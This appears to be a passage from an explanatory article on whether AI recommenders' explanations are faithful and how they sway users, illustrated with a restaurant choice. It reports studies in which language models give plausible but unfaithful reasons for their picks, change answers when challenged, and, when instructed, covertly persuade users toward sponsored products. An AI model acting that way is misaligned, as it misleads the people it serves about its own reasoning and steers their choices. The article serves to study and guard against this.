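An explanation written separately from the ranking can still be unfaithful if the language model writing it is given the wrong record. *X-KGRank* (2026) describes a film recommender in which a scoring model called LightGCN sets the final order and a language model writes the explanation. For films with few ratings, the system searches a database of connections for a direct link between the user and the recommended film, such as the user's five-star rating of *Network*. If it finds none, it tries weaker links, such as films that the same people rated.

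These links give the language model something real to cite, so it should invent less. But LightGCN scores the film in a separate step before the system looks for a link to explain it, so the link may have had little effect on the score. For example, "You gave *Network* five stars" could be true but explain the ranking poorly.

*Rank, Don't Generate* (2026) proposes another way to limit made-up claims. The system extracts statements from reviews, ranks them by how well they explain the match between a user and an item, and shows the top few as the explanation. A diner might then see a real comment about Lotus Table's curries. The explanation is easier to trace to a source, but the comment may not have affected Lotus Table's rank.

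Human approval doesn't solve this problem either. *LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System* (2025) reports that people found its trained model's explanations more compelling, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

### When a language model makes the final choice

Many assistants let the language model choose, because it can weigh requests that no formula anticipates. Suppose the model receives the scores for Lotus Table and Saffron Yard and picks Lotus Table. The record shows what the model received but not how much weight it gave each item. It might have picked Lotus Table for its regional cooking or because it was in the first column, and the record would look the same. Only further tests, such as swapping the columns, could show which.

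The problem can also arise earlier or later in the process. Software can count reviews, but a language model may have to read several pages to give a restaurant 8 for regional cooking, and the record won't show what led to that score. The model that writes the final sentence may also add praise from the press because recommendations often include it. A fixed sentence template would prevent such additions, but the prose would be stiffer.

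*Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution that limits what the model can use when it chooses. The recommender runs the same model twice. In the first pass, the model reads a user's past purchases or visits, including some reviews, and writes short claims about what the user prefers or avoids, citing particular entries. In the second, it receives only those claims and the cited entries and predicts the user's next choice. For a diner, the first pass might produce "prefers regional Thai cooking" and cite her review of a northern Thai café, and the second pass would have no access to the rest of her history.

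The researchers tested each step separately. To check whether a claim depended on its cited entry, they hid that entry and, in a separate run, a comparable entry that the claim did not cite. Hiding the cited entry should reduce the claim's likelihood more than hiding the other one. To check whether the claim affected the recommendation, they deleted the claim but kept the cited entries. This should shrink the lead that the item the user actually chose next had over the alternatives.

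When the model was only asked for claims with citations, the cited entry mattered more than the comparable one in 50.9 per cent of tests on data from the review site Yelp, and deleting a claim reduced the lead in 51.8 per cent. Chance would produce 50 per cent on both. After Hou and colleagues added both tests to the training, the figures rose to 67.4 and 72.6 per cent. The recommendations also improved slightly, with the user's actual next choice among the top ten 4.08 per cent of the time, compared with 3.66 per cent when the model predicted directly from the full history.

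The test figures are less impressive than they look because the researchers trained the model on the same kinds of test they used to evaluate it. A test counts as a success if the lead shrinks by any amount, even if the recommendation stays the same. The paper is an early version, and the caption of its main results table still refers to unfinished experiments.

The two-pass design also can't remove what the model learned in its original training. If that training made the model more likely to name famous restaurants, a restaurant's fame could still affect the second pass, and the claims about the diner's tastes would not include that influence.

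## How do explanations affect diners, and what can a diner check?

An explanation can help a visitor choose well, or it can make her more likely to accept the recommendation. It may do both if Lotus Table suits her. But if she would have been happier at Saffron Yard, an explanation that persuades her to choose Lotus Table leaves her worse off, and a mention of its slow service might have helped her say no.

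Researchers studied this difference long before chatbots. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, 2023) reports that a study from 2000 showed explanations can make people more likely to take a recommendation. In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney of UT Austin tested whether explanations also gave people an accurate impression. Each person rated an item after reading only the explanation, and again after learning more about the item. If the second rating was lower, the explanation had oversold the item.

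Other early results were mixed. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) describes a study that at first found no benefit from explanations. A closer analysis suggested that they helped only when the system had recommended the right option.

### Flattering the wrong film

Balog and colleagues measured how far a one-sided explanation can shift a choice. They asked 129 people which films they had seen and liked, and used the answers to predict their taste. Each person then repeatedly chose between three films they hadn't seen: one predicted to suit them well, one in the middle and one predicted to suit them least. The explanations listed good and bad points from reviews. Normally each film had two of each, but sometimes one film had three or four good points and at most one bad one.

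With balanced explanations, people picked the least suitable film 32 per cent of the time. When its explanation was mostly positive, they picked it 38 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the film that should have suited them best. This is a rise of 6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of almost 19 per cent, and the margins of error overlap. A mostly positive explanation had a larger effect on the middle film, which rose from 28 to 42 per cent.

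This experiment judged people's decisions by whether they chose the film the software predicted they would like best, so the measure was only as accurate as those predictions. Even without explanations, people chose that film only 43 per cent of the time.

### Trusting a chatbot and relying on it

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. The study closest to the Thai dinner, Kim and Lee's *ChatGPT as a Digital Dining Companion* (2026), measured only attitudes. It collected data from 528 people about ChatGPT's restaurant recommendations and found that trust and emotional engagement increased loyalty to the recommendations. It did not measure whether anyone ate better as a result.

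*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) summarises similar studies of other kinds of recommendations. In a 2024 study of 97 people, explanations written by a language model produced more trust and satisfaction than template-based ones. In an older study of 341 people, participants trusted a fitness plan less when the explanation revealed that the system had used their friends' social media activity, which suggests that honesty can reduce trust. A chatbot might lose trust in the same way if it said it chose Lotus Table for its place in a list.

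People may also trust a system less and still follow its answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that answers questions about research papers and shows the evidence for each claim. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this display than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Factual questions make it easier to measure decision quality, because researchers know the right answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 adults difficult questions and a fictional chatbot's answers. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

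| What came with the answer | Agreement when the chatbot was right | Agreement when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the study used questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so the differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas links alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Most of that reduction disappeared when an explanation accompanied the links, which is how a chatbot with web search usually presents a restaurant.

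Participants clicked on the links in only 22 to 28 per cent of cases. When the chatbot was right and gave no links, an explanation reduced the share of participants who would have asked a follow-up question from 71.4 to 28.2 per cent.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar problem with predictions. They asked 320 people to judge whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but no style made them significantly more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

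Choosing a restaurant has no single correct answer, so these figures can't be applied directly to restaurants. But they give reason to expect that an explanation will make a visitor more willing to eat at Lotus Table, whether or not it is a good choice for her.

### When the chatbot has something to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on what happens when a chatbot deliberately promotes certain products. In total, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or one of five chatbots. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored ones were no better than the others on average.

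People chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time when the search page placed such books near the top, and 26.8 per cent of the time when a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them, the rate rose to 61.2 per cent. Only 22.3 per cent of that group reported noticing any bias. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels added, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, a drop that could be due to chance.

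These people did not seem to regret their choices much. When offered a dollar instead of the book, they kept the book about as often as the other participants did. The share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points after the researchers revealed the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues didn't measure whether another book would have suited these people better. Their chatbots were instructed to promote books, so the results don't show that any current assistant promotes restaurants this way, though a diner probably wouldn't notice if one did.

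### What a diner can check in a few minutes

Of the claims in the assistant's explanation, those about the restaurant itself are the easiest to check, and they matter most for dinner.

The diner can start by opening the cited page. She can check that it is about the right Lotus Table, see when it was written, and look for the northern Thai dishes the assistant praised. Even if the page passes these checks, it may not have influenced the assistant's choice, as the citation tests showed.

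Then she should confirm that the restaurant is still open, preferably by phoning or trying to book a table. Closed venues made up fewer than one in 100 mentions in Pitenin's audit, but a phone call is less trouble than a wasted trip, and she can also ask whether the kitchen still cooks northern Thai food.

She can also ask which other restaurants the assistant considered, and what Lotus Table offers that they don't. The assistant may make up this list when she asks, so the list is poor evidence of how it chose Lotus Table. But if it says that Saffron Yard serves only standard curries, she can check Saffron Yard's menu.

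Asking for each restaurant's good and bad points in separate lists may help. In the film experiment, people chose the least suitable film 40 per cent of the time when its list was mostly positive and 19 per cent when it was mostly negative. When the same points were written as prose, the figures were 35 and 23 per cent. The groups were small, but Balog and colleagues suggest that fluent text can hide such differences. A chatbot's explanation of what would have changed its recommendation deserves more caution, because models are poor at judging how large a change would be needed.

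Finally, she can repeat the question in a new chat, with any memory feature switched off so that the model doesn't stick to its earlier recommendation. One repeat isn't enough, because answers to identical requests vary so much. If Lotus Table comes first in four chats out of five, the assistant probably has a fairly stable preference for it. Five different winners would suggest that it has no stable preference. Even so, agreement between five chats is weaker evidence than agreement between five friends, because the same model may repeat the same mistake each time.

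### An experiment with 40 chats

None of these checks shows whether the newspaper notice caused the recommendation. A patient diner could test that by writing short descriptions of five Thai restaurants and making two versions of the list that differ only in the entry for Lotus Table. One version includes the city paper's notice, and the other replaces it with a neutral sentence of the same length.

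She then pastes each version into 20 new chats, with web search and memory switched off, and asks the assistant to pick one restaurant. She shuffles the list for every chat but uses the same 20 orders for both versions, so that a tendency to pick the first restaurant listed can't favour either version. Alternating between the versions is also sensible, in case the company updates the model halfway through.

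Suppose Lotus Table wins 14 times with the notice and five times without it. Those are shares of 70 and 25 per cent, a difference of 45 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, and a standard formula gives a rough margin of error:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.28

Each term under the square root measures how much one of the shares would vary by chance between sets of 20 chats. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times the square root on either side of the observed difference, here from 17 to 73 points. If she repeated the experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The approximation is crude with only 20 chats in each group.

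The notice therefore very probably helped Lotus Table, but its effect could be moderate or very large. To reduce the margin to 10 points, she would need about 150 chats with each version. A small test is even less useful when the effect is small. If Lotus Table had won 11 times with the notice and nine times without it, the interval would run from −21 to 41 points, so the notice could have helped, hurt or done nothing.

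She can also compare the results with the assistant's explanations. If the notice helped this much but the assistant rarely mentioned it in the 14 answers that picked Lotus Table, the notice was an unverbalised factor. If Lotus Table had won equally often with both versions and the assistant had still credited the newspaper, she would have reason to doubt that explanation.

This experiment tests only how the assistant chooses from a list, not how a restaurant gets onto it. In an ordinary search, the notice might be what brings Lotus Table into the results, even if it makes no difference once the model has all five names. Inventing the restaurants' names would keep press coverage in the model's training data from affecting the test, but the diner would then learn about the assistant's general habits and not about the place where she plans to eat.

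### "Are you sure that was the reason?"

Asking the assistant directly takes much less time than running 40 chats, but the reply is only another self-explanation. Either "Yes, the reviews were decisive" or an apology followed by a different reason would fit the conversation.

If a chatbot gives a different reason when a diner questions its recommendation, the new reason doesn't reveal the true cause either. It may be a response to the diner's doubt. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which models often changed their answers when challenged, or even when asked the same question again.

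A longer conversation may also make a diner more confident without giving her better evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received advice from assistants that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. Conversations with the assistants were substantially more persuasive than fixed hints. It is more useful for a diner to ask for something she can verify elsewhere, such as the date of a newspaper review or the name of the dish it praised.

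### One dinner and a restaurant's income

For one dinner, it is usually enough to confirm that Lotus Table is open and look at the menu. Most visitors risk only a disappointing meal, but someone with a serious allergy risks more and should ask the restaurant, not the chatbot.

Effects too small for any single diner to detect add up for restaurants over many diners. Suppose list position matters as much for restaurants as it did in the hotel experiment, where a hotel listed first was 3.7 percentage points more likely to be recommended than one listed fifth. If an assistant answered 1,000 requests for Thai food in a month, moving from fifth place to first would bring a restaurant 37 more recommendations.

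Studies from before chatbots show that a restaurant's online rating can affect its business. Pitenin cites a 2016 study by Luca, which found that an extra star on Yelp raised the revenue of independent restaurants by 5 to 9 per cent. He also cites a 2012 study, which found that a rating just high enough to display an extra half-star made a restaurant 19 percentage points more likely to sell out in the evening.

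There is less evidence about recommendations by AI assistants. Pitenin cites work by Iannelli and Ai (2026), who matched people's conversations with assistants to their later browsing. Among people who had shown no interest in a brand before, a recommendation raised searches for it by 4.3 percentage points and visits to its website by 2.4 points. These figures are for brands in general and don't measure bookings.

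Restaurant owners have a harder time checking a chatbot's recommendations than diners do. An owner who asks a chatbot for Thai restaurants once and doesn't see her own has learned almost nothing, because the next answer may include it. She needs to ask many times, in different words and on more than one assistant, to find out how often it appears.
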